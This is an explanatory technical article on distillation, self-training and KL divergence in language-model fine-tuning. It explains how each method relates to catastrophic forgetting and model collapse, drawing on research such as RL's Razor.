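# KL-based distillation and training on a model's own outputs: what each preserves, and when self-training collapses

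## Distillation, self-training and what can be lost

Knowledge distillation trains one machine-learning model, the student, to reproduce the behaviour of another, the teacher. Self-training fine-tunes a model on answers it generated. Developers of large language models use these methods to give a small model the abilities of a large one, to add a skill, or to restore a skill that earlier training damaged, all with fewer human-written examples. Either method can also make a model worse. How much of the model's ability survives depends on what it learns to predict, whose text it trains on, and whether anything outside the model (a frozen teacher, real data, a program that checks answers) constrains its training. Comparisons between methods often change two of these factors at once.

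### Predicting the next token

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and whatever text already follows it (together, the prefix), the model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. To produce text, a program draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the prefix and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of these steps:

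$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_t p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The program can change the distribution before it samples a token. The model computes a raw score, or logit, $z_i$ for each token, and the token's probability is $e^{z_i/T} / \sum_j e^{z_j/T}$, where $T$ is the temperature. A temperature below 1 favours the most likely tokens, and one above 1 spreads probability more evenly. Truncation discards unlikely tokens, for instance all but the ten most likely. Only text sampled at $T = 1$ without truncation follows the model's own distribution.

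Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) takes a set of prompts with written answers and adjusts the model's weights to raise the probability of each answer token, given the prompt and the answer tokens before it. The procedure is the same whether the answers come from people, another model or the model itself.

### Hard and soft targets

Suppose the prefix is "The capital of Australia is" and the two models assign these probabilities (the numbers are invented):

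| Next token | Teacher | Student | Push from the hard target "Canberra" | Push from the soft target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.90 | 0.60 | +0.40 | +0.30 |
| Sydney | 0.07 | 0.30 | −0.30 | −0.23 |
| Melbourne | 0.02 | 0.05 | −0.05 | −0.03 |
| All others | 0.01 | 0.05 | −0.05 | −0.04 |

A hard target is a single token, which training treats as having probability 1. A soft target is the teacher's full probability distribution over tokens. In both cases, the push on a token's logit equals the target probability minus the student's. If the hard target is "Canberra", training keeps pushing "Sydney" down toward probability 0. With the soft target, it stops once "Sydney" reaches the teacher's probability of 0.07.

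Over many draws the difference averages out. If the hard targets are random samples from the teacher at temperature 1, "Canberra" appears about 90% of the time and "Sydney" about 7%, so the average push matches the last column. *On-Policy Distillation*, an October 2025 research post by Kevin Lu and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines, makes the same point about whole sequences: sampled text is an unbiased estimate of the teacher's distribution and leads to the same objective. But sampled targets are noisier. The contrast is sharpest when student and teacher are the same model, because a soft target then exerts no push, while sampled tokens nearly always exert some, and those pushes cancel only on average. The two kinds of target also stop being equivalent if someone selects the text or samples it at another temperature.

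The name "distillation" comes from Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, who credited Rich Caruana and his collaborators with an earlier version. They argued that a model's probabilities for wrong answers carry information. For example, a picture of a BMW is much more likely to be mistaken for a garbage truck than for a carrot. On handwritten digits, their large network made 67 errors and their small network made 146, but the small network made only 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's soft targets. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, applied the idea to machine translation and trained students on whole sentences from the teacher. They chose those sentences with beam search, which looks for the most likely sentence, rather than sampling at random, even though the sentence from the narrowest search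 held on average only 1.3% of the teacher's probability for German to English.

In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) calls the word "distillation" overloaded, because people now use it for any training on a stronger model's outputs as well as for matching its probabilities.

### The target and the text

A hard or soft target specifies what the student should predict after a given prefix, but not where the prefix comes from. Song and Zheng (2026) make this distinction central to *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*. In use, a student continues from its own earlier tokens, so if it makes a mistake the teacher never makes, it must go on from a prefix unlike anything in the teacher's text. Song and Zheng cite a worst-case result from imitation learning in which a student with a small error rate $\epsilon$ on the expert's own states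 can accumulate a total error of order $\epsilon T^2$ over $T$ steps, so doubling the length may quadruple the total error. Expert guidance on the states the student itself reaches can improve on this if the expert can recover from the student's mistakes. Lambert treats the bound as an analogy for language models because its assumptions do not fit them cleanly.

Crossing the target with the text gives four cells.

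| Target | A fixed set of text | The student's current output |
|---|---|---|
| **Sampled token** | Ordinary SFT, on answers from people or a teacher; self-training on answers generated once | Self-training with new answers at every step |
| **Teacher's full distribution** | Offline distillation | On-policy distillation |

Text is on-policy if the current version of the student generated it, and off-policy otherwise. The two columns are the ends of a scale. *On-policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2023) introduces a method with a parameter that sets the share of training text the student generates, where 0 is offline distillation and 1 is on-policy distillation.

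Self-training is hard to place in the table because its text becomes less on-policy as training proceeds. A model's answers are on-policy when it generates them, but each training step moves the model away from the version that produced them. Song and Zheng note that rescoring old text with the teacher updates the target but leaves the text just as stale. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) studies an intermediate case, in which a model generates new answers at the start of each pass through the data instead of at every step. The term "on-policy" is also used loosely. In reinforcement learning it means text from exactly the current model, but according to Lambert, researchers who train on human preferences also apply it to text from the checkpoint they started with.

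Many implementations also blur the distinction between the rows. In the Thinking Machines experiments with on-policy distillation, the teacher supplies its probability only for the token that the student sampled. The method still belongs in the bottom row because its update raises a token's probability if the teacher gives it a higher probability than the student does, and lowers it if the teacher gives it a lower one, whereas SFT raises the probability of every token in the text.

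Reinforcement learning also trains on the student's current output, with a reward in place of a teacher. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), the variant that recurs in this literature. GRPO samples a group of answers to one question and scores each one. In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), how strongly training favours or disfavours an answer depends on its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one answer in four is right, its tokens gain probability and the tokens of the other three lose some. If all four are right, their rewards are equal and provide no training signal.

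### Three practices called training on a model's own outputs

**One round of unfiltered samples.** A developer samples answers from a model and runs SFT on all of them without checking any. Two teams did this and reported opposite results. Thinking Machines sampled from Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, at temperature 1, and found that training on the samples lowered its instruction-following score at every practical learning rate. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, sampled from a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with a shifted temperature and truncation, and its score on a set of programming problems rose from 42.4% to 55.3%. The results are compatible because the teams measured different skills and trained on different distributions. Samples at temperature 1 follow the model's existing distribution, while the reshaped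 samples follow one that happens to suit programming. Zhang and colleagues call their method self-distillation, but it counts as self-training in the table above because its targets are sampled tokens.

In one or more rounds of training on selected answers, the model generates candidates, a check discards the bad ones, and SFT runs on the rest. Chen and colleagues kept only correct answers. *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026) samples several solutions from the model and filters them with a verification step before fine-tuning. Selection changes the training target. If a model solves a problem in three attempts out of ten, filtering raises the share of correct samples from 30% to 100%, but the remaining samples contain only the kinds of solution that the model could already reach. *The Verifier is the Curriculum* (2026), which studies repeated rounds of this in programming, takes its title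 from the consequence that the model learns whatever the filter accepts, because the filter determines the next training set.

In some self-training experiments, each new model trains only on text generated by the previous one. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a critique of this research, point out that many prominent studies delete all earlier data after each round, and they argue that this is not a realistic model of how laboratories build large models. Poor results from such a chain are therefore weak evidence against a single round of training on checked answers.

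### Three kinds of loss

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities when a model trains on something new. Chen and colleagues measure it with a pair of numbers. The gain is the rise in accuracy on the task in training. The drop is the average fall in accuracy on $M$ other tasks:

$$\text{drop} = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{j=1}^{M} \left( \text{accuracy before}_j - \text{accuracy after}_j \right)$$

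An average like this can hide large changes on individual tasks, since a ten-point fall on one and a ten-point rise on another average to zero.

A model may also keep all its old skills but fail to apply what it has newly learned to unfamiliar questions. For example, fine-tuning on worked solutions might raise its score on problems of the same form but not on problems that need the same idea in another form. Lambert discusses this failure of generalisation separately from forgetting. An early experiment by Hinton and colleagues shows how much soft targets can help a student generalise beyond its training examples. They removed every image of the digit 3 from the student's training set, yet it recognised 98.6% of the threes in the test set after they corrected one number, its bias towards answering "3". They chose that correction by its effect on the same test, which inflates the figure, but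 the student had clearly learned a lot about what a 3 looks like from the teacher's probabilities on other digits.

The remaining loss builds up over successive rounds, as models lose variety or accuracy. Researchers call this model collapse, but they define it differently. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in 28 papers. Three concern error on real data, which may rise catastrophically, rise at all, or rise without limit. Four concern the model's outputs, in which variety shrinks towards zero, whole categories vanish or blur together, rare cases disappear, or things appear that the real data would never contain. The last concerns scale, where extra data no longer helps at the expected rate. Whether a model has collapsed can depend on which definition is used. In one study of an image generator, the error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The researchers called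 this collapse because the error had risen, but another group said of the same result that the model had not collapsed because the error had stopped rising.

### What the recurring tests measure

IFEval, introduced in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023), measures whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum word count or a ban on commas. It has 541 prompts and 25 kinds of instruction, and it does not measure answer quality. GPT-4 scored 76.9% when a prompt counted only if the response followed every instruction in it, and 83.6% when each instruction counted separately.

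MMLU, from *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), tests knowledge with multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. MATH, from *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021), consists of 12,500 problems from high-school competitions and scores only the final answer. AIME is a harder American school competition with fifteen questions per exam, so a single answer can change a score by several percentage points.

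For each problem, pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct, and a benchmark reports the average over its problems. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) gives the usual estimate. Generate $n$ answers, count the $c$ correct ones, and compute

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

With 50 correct answers out of 200, pass@1 is 25% and pass@10 is about 95%. *A Survey on Evaluating Large Language Models in Code Generation Tasks* (2024) describes pass@5 and pass@10 as measures of diversity. For example, if one model always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest, and another solves every problem on half of its attempts, both score 50% on pass@1. On pass@10, the first still scores 50%, while the second scores 99.9%.

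A rising pass@k is limited evidence of variety, because greater accuracy also raises it. If the chance of solving a hard problem goes from 5% to 10% per attempt, pass@5 goes from 23% to 41%, even if the attempts are no more varied. A warning sign is pass@1 rising while pass@k stays flat or falls, which means the model has become more reliable on problems it could already solve but hasn't learned to solve new ones.

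## KL divergence as a measure of how far a model has moved

Benchmark scores reveal a lost ability only if someone tests for it. Comparing the probabilities that two models give to the same answers is more direct, because it registers any change in behaviour on a prompt, whether or not a benchmark scores it. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions $p$ and $q$ over the possible answers $y$ to a prompt,

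$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_y p(y) \log \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

The logarithm compares an answer's probabilities under $p$ and $q$, and the probability under $p$ sets the answer's weight in the sum. Individual terms can be negative, but the sum cannot, and it equals zero only if $p$ and $q$ are identical. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If every answer possible under $p$ is twice as likely under $p$ as under $q$, the divergence is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69 nats.

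Suppose a model answers a question with A 40% of the time, with B 10% of the time and with C the other 50%. A and B are correct and C is wrong. (The numbers are invented.) Training could produce several models that never give the wrong answer:

| Model | A (correct) | B (correct) | C (wrong) | Nats from the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 80/20 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 | ln 2 = 0.69 |
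| Even split | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | ln 2.5 = 0.92 |
| Always A | 1 | 0 | 0 | ln 2.5 = 0.92 |
| Always B | 0 | 1 | 0 | ln 10 = 2.30 |

The last column is KL(trained ‖ original). All four trained models score 100% on this question, but the KL for "always B" is more than three times that of the 80/20 model. Much of the research on forgetting is based on the idea that a solution closer to the original does less damage to the model's other abilities.

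### Adding up over tokens

The probability of an answer is a product of token probabilities, so the logarithm of the ratio is a sum over tokens. Averaging that sum over answers drawn from $p$ gives the chain rule:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p} \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid y_{<t}) \,\|\, q(\cdot \mid y_{<t})\big)$$

In the example, suppose the first token commits the model to a sound method or a faulty one, with equal probability. The faulty method leads to C. After the sound method, the second token gives A 80% of the time and B 20%. The 80/20 model differs from the original only at the first token, where it always chooses the sound method, and this contributes $\ln 2 = 0.69$ to the KL divergence. The "always B" model makes the same change and also raises B from 20% to 100% at the second token, which adds $\ln 5 = 1.61$, for a total of 2.30.

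The per-token terms add up, so long answers accumulate large divergences. A shift of 0.01 nats per token comes to 5 nats over 500 tokens, so a KL figure means little unless the reader knows whether it is per token or per answer.

A language model has too many possible answers to sum over, so researchers estimate the divergence from samples. The simplest way to estimate KL($p$ ‖ $q$) is to draw answers from $p$ and average $\log(p(y)/q(y))$. This estimate is right on average but noisy, and it can be negative even though the true divergence cannot. For example, suppose A and B are correct answers and C is wrong. The original model answers A 40% of the time, B 10% and C 50%, and the trained model answers A 72%, B 18% and C 10%. KL(original ‖ trained) is 0.51 nats, but one answer sampled from the original gives −0.59 if it is correct and +1.61 if it is wrong. Three samples are all correct one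 time in eight, and the estimate is then −0.59.

In *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) keep the sampled answers but compute the exact divergence over the whole vocabulary at every prefix. They prove that this estimator has the same average as one that uses only the sampled tokens, and never a higher variance. In the two-token example it removes the noise, because the models differ only at the first token. Soft targets are less noisy than hard ones for the same reason, since they use the whole distribution instead of a single token.

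### The two directions

KL(p ‖ q) and KL(q ‖ p) usually differ. Forward KL, KL(reference ‖ trained), averages over the reference model's outputs and is large if the trained model has almost stopped producing some of them. Reverse KL, KL(trained ‖ reference), averages over the trained model's outputs and is large if many of them are outputs that the reference model rarely produces.

Suppose training cuts B from 10% to 0.01% and leaves the ratio of A to C unchanged. The forward KL is 0.60 nats and the reverse KL only 0.10. If B falls to zero, the forward KL becomes infinite while the reverse KL hardly changes. A model can therefore lose a minority solution, or a rarely used skill, while the reverse KL stays small.

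For this reason, researchers call forward KL mode-covering and reverse KL mode-seeking, where a mode is a peak of the distribution. In simulations by Chen and colleagues, the direction that preserved more depended on whether the starting model had one peak or two, so minimising forward KL did not always preserve more, despite its label.

For whole answers, the direction also determines which model's text to average over. Forward KL averages over the reference's text, and reverse KL averages over the trained model's. A developer who computes the divergence token by token can choose the direction and the source of the text separately, for instance by applying forward KL at each token of text that the trained model wrote. That is a legitimate training objective, but summing it over tokens does not give the forward KL between the two models' answers.

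### What supervised fine-tuning minimises

When a student $\pi_\theta$ trains on answers sampled from a teacher $\pi_T$, the expected loss is

$$-\sum_y \pi_T(y) \log \pi_\theta(y) = \mathrm{KL}(\pi_T \,\|\, \pi_\theta) + H(\pi_T)$$

The last term, $H(\pi_T) = -\sum_y \pi_T(y)\log \pi_T(y)$, is the teacher's entropy, a measure of how varied its answers are. It doesn't depend on the student, so lowering the loss means lowering the forward KL. If the teacher is the 80/20 model and the student starts as the original, the loss starts at 1.19 nats, made up of 0.69 of divergence and 0.50 of entropy that remains even for a student that matches the teacher exactly.

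By the chain rule, training on the teacher's full distribution at every prefix of the same text minimises the same forward KL, with less noise.

This equivalence holds only with plenty of samples. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) describes supervised training as minimising divergence from the empirical distribution of the training set, which may be quite unlike the teacher's. If a developer samples one answer from the 80/20 teacher and trains on it many times, there is an 80% chance that the target is "always A" and a 20% chance that it is "always B". The student can then recover the 80/20 ratio only by pooling what it learns from many similar prompts. Soft targets help because, even if the sampled answer is B, the target at the second token is still 80% A and 20% B.

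### What reward with a KL penalty minimises

Reinforcement learning for language models often includes a penalty for moving away from the original model $\pi_0$. With a reward $r(y)$ and a penalty weight $\beta$, training maximises

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[r(y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

To find the best model, define a version of the original that gives more weight to high-reward answers:

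$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

It follows that $\log \pi_0(y) = \log \pi^*(y) - r(y)/\beta + \log Z$. Substituting this into the penalty gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi^*) + \tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[r(y)] - \log Z$$

and once this expression goes back into $J$, the two reward terms cancel:

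$$J(\theta) = -\beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi^*) + \beta \log Z$$

Since $Z$ does not depend on $\theta$, maximising the penalised reward is the same as minimising reverse KL to $\pi^*$. Korbak and colleagues interpret this as Bayesian updating, with the original model as the prior and the reward as evidence, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof with $\beta$ written out. The divergence from $\pi^*$, which training reduces, is easy to confuse with the penalty, which measures divergence from the original model $\pi_0$.

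In the example, a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong answer earns 0. With $\beta = 1$, the target answers A 58% of the time, B 15% and C 27%, and its KL divergence from the original is 0.11 nats. With $\beta = 0.1$, C falls to about one answer in 22,000. The ratio of A to B is 4 to 1 at every positive $\beta$, because both answers earn the same reward. At $\beta = 0$, the objective does not constrain that ratio, and all four always-correct models tie. If one answer earns more than every other answer, the best model at $\beta = 0$ gives only that answer, which Korbak and colleagues call distribution collapse.

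Supervised fine-tuning minimises forward KL and penalised reinforcement learning minimises reverse KL, so the direction may contribute to any difference in forgetting. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) analyses a model that produces old behaviour with probability $w$ and new behaviour with probability $1-w$. In the simplest case, where the two do not overlap, forward KL to data containing only new behaviour includes the term $-\log(1-w)$. This term is smallest at $w = 0$, so fine-tuning pushes the probability of the old behaviour towards zero even if the model represents that behaviour perfectly. In the paper's analysis of reverse KL, the old behaviour survives.

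But that comparison changes the target as well as the direction of KL. The reverse-KL target contains a fixed share of old behaviour, while the fine-tuning data contain none. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan also show that if a fraction $\lambda$ of the fine-tuning data is old, the best model under forward KL keeps exactly that fraction. Reverse KL to a target with no old behaviour would be infinite for any $w$ above zero. Their result therefore supports keeping old behaviour in the target at least as much as it supports either direction. Penalised reinforcement learning keeps old behaviour in the target because $\pi^*$ is a reweighted $\pi_0$.

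### The nearest model that is always right

Among the always-correct models in the table, the 80/20 model is closest to the original. The pattern is general. Let $S$ be the set of correct answers and $\pi_0(S)$ the original's chance of giving one. For any model $q$ that is always correct,

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathrm{KL}\big(q \,\|\, \pi_0(\cdot \mid S)\big) - \log \pi_0(S)$$

Here $\pi_0(\cdot \mid S)$ is the original model's distribution conditioned on being correct, which drops the wrong answers and scales up the others by the same factor. The last term is the same for every $q$, and the first is zero only if $q$ equals that conditioned distribution. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) prove this as a lemma in *RL's Razor*. The minimum divergence needed for perfect accuracy therefore depends on how often the original model was right: 0.11 nats if it was right 90% of the time,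 0.69 at 50% and 4.61 at 1%. Any further divergence comes from changing which correct answers the model prefers. For "always B", this further divergence is the 1.61 nats from the second token.

Sampling answers from the original model and discarding the wrong ones draws from exactly this nearest distribution. A round of self-training on checked answers therefore has the closest possible target, as long as the developer keeps the samples in their natural proportions. (Removing duplicates would pull the target towards the even split.) Correct answers from another model may give a more distant target, for example if that model always answers B. However, Chen and colleagues found substantial forgetting even after self-training on checked answers, so a nearby target isn't enough to prevent forgetting.

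Shenfeld and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning finds the nearest always-correct model even without a KL penalty. Their proof treats training as repeatedly filtering the current model's answers for correctness, then fitting the model to those that remain. The proof requires each fit to be exact, or nearly so, and the set of possible models to have a geometry that they acknowledge neural networks generally lack.

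Ordinary training takes a small gradient step instead of completing each fit, and this matters even in the A/B/C example. If a model with three freely adjustable logits follows the exact gradient of expected reward in tiny steps, the logit of A at first rises four times as fast as that of B, because A is four times as likely. By the time accuracy reaches 99%, the model answers A 96% of the time and B only 3%. It is then 0.76 nats from the original, compared with 0.64 for the nearest model with the same accuracy. Reinforcement learning does favour a nearby solution here, much nearer than "always B", but not the nearest one.

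Forward KL cannot rank always-correct models if the original model ever errs, because it is infinite for all of them. Here the original gives the wrong answer C half the time and an always-correct model never does, so the sum contains the infinite term $0.5 \log(0.5/0)$. The appendix of *RL's Razor* nonetheless defines its ideal training labels as the always-correct distribution with the smallest forward KL from the original. The lemma avoids this problem by using reverse KL.

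Allowing a few errors makes forward KL finite again. Suppose the original is correct with probability $s$ and the trained model $q$ with probability $a < 1$. Since right and wrong answers do not overlap, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan's method of splitting the divergence gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, q) = s \log \frac{s}{a} + (1-s) \log \frac{1-s}{1-a} + s\,K_{\text{right}} + (1-s)\,K_{\text{wrong}}$$

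where $K_{\text{right}}$ and $K_{\text{wrong}}$ are the divergences within each group of answers. Both vanish if $q$ keeps the original's proportions within each group. Reverse KL splits in a similar way and has the same minimum, so the nearest model answers A with probability $0.8a$, B with $0.2a$ and C with $1-a$.

| Accuracy of the nearest model | Forward KL (nats) | Reverse KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
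| 90% | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| 99% | 1.61 | 0.64 |
| 99.9% | 2.76 | 0.69 |

Reverse KL levels off at $\ln 2$, while forward KL keeps growing as the last errors disappear. A large forward KL on a new task may therefore mean only that training has nearly eliminated a common mistake.

### How much a small shift guarantees

Let $f$ be any score between 0 and 1, such as whether an answer is correct. The largest change in average score that is possible between two models is their total variation distance, $\mathrm{TV}(p,q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_y |p(y) - q(y)|$. Pinsker's inequality limits this distance in terms of KL:

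$$\big|\mathbb{E}_p[f] - \mathbb{E}_q[f]\big| \;\le\; \mathrm{TV}(p,q) \;\le\; \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)}$$

A KL divergence of 0.02 nats limits the change in accuracy to 10 percentage points, and 0.68 nats limits it to 58. At 2 nats the limit is 100 points, which rules nothing out. Total variation is the same in both directions, so the inequality holds for KL in either direction. For the 80/20 model, the inequality allows a change of 59 points, and accuracy actually changes by 50. For "always B", it gives no guarantee.

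Few training runs stay in the range where the bound is useful. Chen and colleagues estimated forward KL from the original for two small models after three kinds of training on each of three tasks. The 18 values ranged from 0.4 to more than 1,250 nats, and 16 were above 2.

The same KL divergence per token allows a larger change in score when answers are longer. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, combine Pinsker's inequality with the chain rule to bound this change. For answers of up to $H$ tokens with a mean divergence of $d$ nats per token, a 0-to-1 score can change by at most $\sqrt{Hd/2}$. Even 0.001 nats per token allows a change of 0.5 over 500 tokens, and over 4,000 tokens the bound exceeds 1, so it no longer limits the score.

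The bound also applies to averages. A mean of 0.02 nats over 100 prompts could come from 2 nats on one prompt and zero on the others. The model could then fail completely on that prompt.

A large KL divergence does not imply damage. If a model learns to open every answer with a greeting that the original used once in a million answers, its KL divergence from the original is at least 13.8 nats, but all its answers may still be correct.

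### Prompts outside the measurement

Pinsker's inequality applies only to the prompts on which the KL divergence was measured. To bound the loss in translation performance, one needs the KL on translation prompts. A program that reproduced the original model's probabilities exactly on every mathematics prompt would have zero KL on mathematics, even if it printed nonsense on all other prompts.

Neural networks are not arbitrary programs, because the same weights serve many tasks. Luo and colleagues use a standard approximation that makes it possible to state what sharing weights would have to achieve. For a small change $\Delta$ in the weights, the KL on a set of prompts is roughly $\frac{1}{2}\Delta^\top F \Delta$. The matrix $F$, the Fisher information, records how strongly the model's probabilities on those prompts respond to each small change in the weights. Write $F_{\text{new}}$ for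 the training prompts and $F_{\text{old}}$ for prompts that test an earlier skill. A small shift on the new prompts limits the shift on the old ones if, for some moderate constant $c$,

$$\Delta^\top F_{\text{old}}\, \Delta \;\le\; c\, \Delta^\top F_{\text{new}}\, \Delta$$

Training must not change the weights in ways that barely affect the new task but strongly affect the old one. The definition of KL does not ensure this.

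Evidence is mixed on whether KL divergence on a new task predicts forgetting in practice. Shenfeld and colleagues report that it predicts forgetting well, though they say they lack a mechanistic explanation. Luo and colleagues trained models that process images and text on five tasks in sequence, using GRPO with and without a KL penalty on the current task. The penalty consistently reduced how well the models learned each new task. It did not reliably improve final accuracy across the three model sizes, though the 4-billion-parameter model finished with an average of 52.2% with the penalty and 48.5% without it.

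Theorems establish the target of each objective, which always-correct distribution is nearest, and how far a score can move on the measured prompts. We need experiments to find out whether an optimiser reaches that nearest distribution, and whether staying close on the training prompts protects other abilities.

### Near the teacher or near the original

Distillation reduces a student's divergence from its teacher, but the argument about forgetting concerns its divergence from the original model. A student that perfectly copies an "always B" teacher is zero nats from the teacher and 2.30 nats from the original model. If the teacher is the 80/20 model, a perfect copy is 0.69 nats from the original. If the teacher is a frozen copy of the original, the two divergences are the same.

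When the teacher is close to the original model but not identical to it, adding the student-teacher and teacher-original divergences doesn't bound the divergence between student and original, because KL does not obey the triangle inequality. Total variation does, so Pinsker's inequality still limits how much the student's score can differ from the original's on the measured prompts. If student and teacher differ by 0.02 nats, and teacher and original by another 0.02, the student's score is within 20 points of the original's.

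A teacher can also move during training. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Denser ≠ Better*, study self-distillation in which the teacher has extra information in its prompt and its weights follow the student's. After each step, the teacher's new weights are $1-\alpha$ times its old weights plus $\alpha$ times the student's. At $\alpha = 5\%$, the starting weights still make up 60% of the teacher after ten steps but less than 1% after a hundred. Student and teacher can stay close at every step while both drift away from the original model. Setting $\alpha$ to zero freezes the teacher's weights, but the extra information in its prompt can still make its answers differ from the original model's.

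## Reinforcement learning against fine-tuning: KL as a predictor of forgetting

In *RL's Razor*, posted in September 2025 and published at ICLR in 2026, Shenfeld and colleagues report that a model's KL divergence from the original on the new task predicts how much it loses of its other abilities, whatever the training method. They also report that reinforcement learning (RL) causes less forgetting than SFT because it moves the model less.

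### The comparison

The team trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a small open model, on mathematics, chemistry questions and calls to software tools. In a fourth experiment, OpenVLA 7B, a robot-control model, learned to pick up a can in a simulator. RL and SFT used the same prompts. The language-model RL runs used GRPO with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, and no run had a KL penalty. SFT needs answers to train on, so the team collected correct ones from DeepSeek R1 for mathematics, GPT-4o for chemistry and an older robot model for the can.

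Six benchmarks unrelated to the training measured forgetting in the language models: MMLU, IFEval, two tests of common sense (HellaSwag and WinoGrande), a test of popular misconceptions (TruthfulQA) and a set of short programming problems (HumanEval). For the robot, the test was opening and closing drawers.

The team trained dozens of models per method with different settings, because a higher learning rate tends to increase both learning and forgetting, so comparing one run of each method would mean little. They then compared the best trade-offs, meaning the models that no other run beat on both the new task and the old ones. As the new skill improved, scores on the old benchmarks stayed almost level with RL but fell with SFT. The drop was steepest in mathematics, where small gains on the new task came with large losses on the old benchmarks. In chemistry and tool use, SFT lowered the old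 scores only a little at moderate accuracy on the new task, but much more at high accuracy. Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion parameters showed the same SFT trade-off in chemistry.

RL also changed the model's internal activations less than SFT did. The measure was how closely each trained model matched the original in which paragraphs produced similar activations, using random Wikipedia paragraphs unrelated to the training. The score was 0.94 after RL and 0.56 after SFT, for models with similar accuracy on the new task.

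### A toy task with many right answers

Training language models to convergence hundreds of times would take too much compute, so the team built a small analogue called ParityMNIST. A network sees a handwritten digit and must name any digit of the same parity. For a picture of a 6, the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct, and so is any mixture of them. This imitates a language task with many correct answers.

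The network first learned two tasks together, ParityMNIST and FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing), from 500 images each. In this stage, each ParityMNIST label was a random digit of the right parity. The team then trained the network further on ParityMNIST alone and measured how much it forgot of FashionMNIST.

SFT used two arbitrary labelings. One labeled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1. The other drew labels from 0 and 4 for even digits and from 1 and 5 for odd ones. To compare them, suppose the starting network were always right and spread its answers evenly over the five correct digits. A model that always answers 0 to even digits would be $\ln 5 = 1.61$ nats from it in reverse KL, and one that splits evenly between 0 and 4 would be $\ln 2.5 = 0.92$ nats away. RL rewards any digit of the right parity, so its reward doesn't favor 0 or 4 over the other even digits. Varying the learning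 rate, schedule and checkpoint produced about 500 models per method.

### The forgetting law

When Shenfeld and colleagues plotted forgetting against forward KL on ParityMNIST, the RL and SFT models fell on one curve, even though the two SFT labelings gave different trade-offs between learning and forgetting. A quadratic fit accounted for 96% of the variance in forgetting ($R^2 = 0.96$). The researchers call this relationship an empirical forgetting law.

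For the language models, the $R^2$ was 0.71. The team attribute the remaining scatter to noise in their estimates of KL and accuracy, and note that the errors of the fit average zero. This average does not rule out other causes of forgetting, because the errors of any least-squares fit with a constant term average zero.

They also compared forward KL with rival predictors, in the toy task only:

| Change from the original model | $R^2$ with forgetting |
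|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL | 0.93 |
| Total variation | 0.80 |
| Output probabilities, L2 distance | 0.56 |
| Weights, L1 distance | 0.34 |
| Weights, Fisher-weighted L2 distance | 0.58 |
| Weights, spectral norm | 0.58 |
| Activations, L1 distance | 0.52 |
| Activations, L2 distance | 0.55 |

Changes in behaviour on the new task predicted forgetting much better than changes in the weights did. The Fisher-weighted result is surprising because the team computed the Fisher matrix on the old task, so it should show which weight changes matter for that task, but the Fisher approximation holds only for small changes. The gap between forward and reverse KL is small, and each figure has an uncertainty of 0.01.

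The team also checked a claim that RL forgets less because it updates only a few weights. They traced the sparse updates to bfloat16, a low-precision number format that rounds away very small changes. With 32-bit numbers, RL changed weights throughout the network and performed just as well.

### Three tests of cause

KL and forgetting could correlate across training runs because aggressive training raises both. So Shenfeld and colleagues ran three experiments that varied the source of the training signal.

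In the toy task, the network was fine-tuned on labels from the correct distribution closest to the starting network's own, which is in effect that network's output with the wrong digits filtered out. SFT on these labels retained more than RL did and gave the best trade-off of any method. The label distribution was fixed before training, so this result required neither a reward nor fresh samples.

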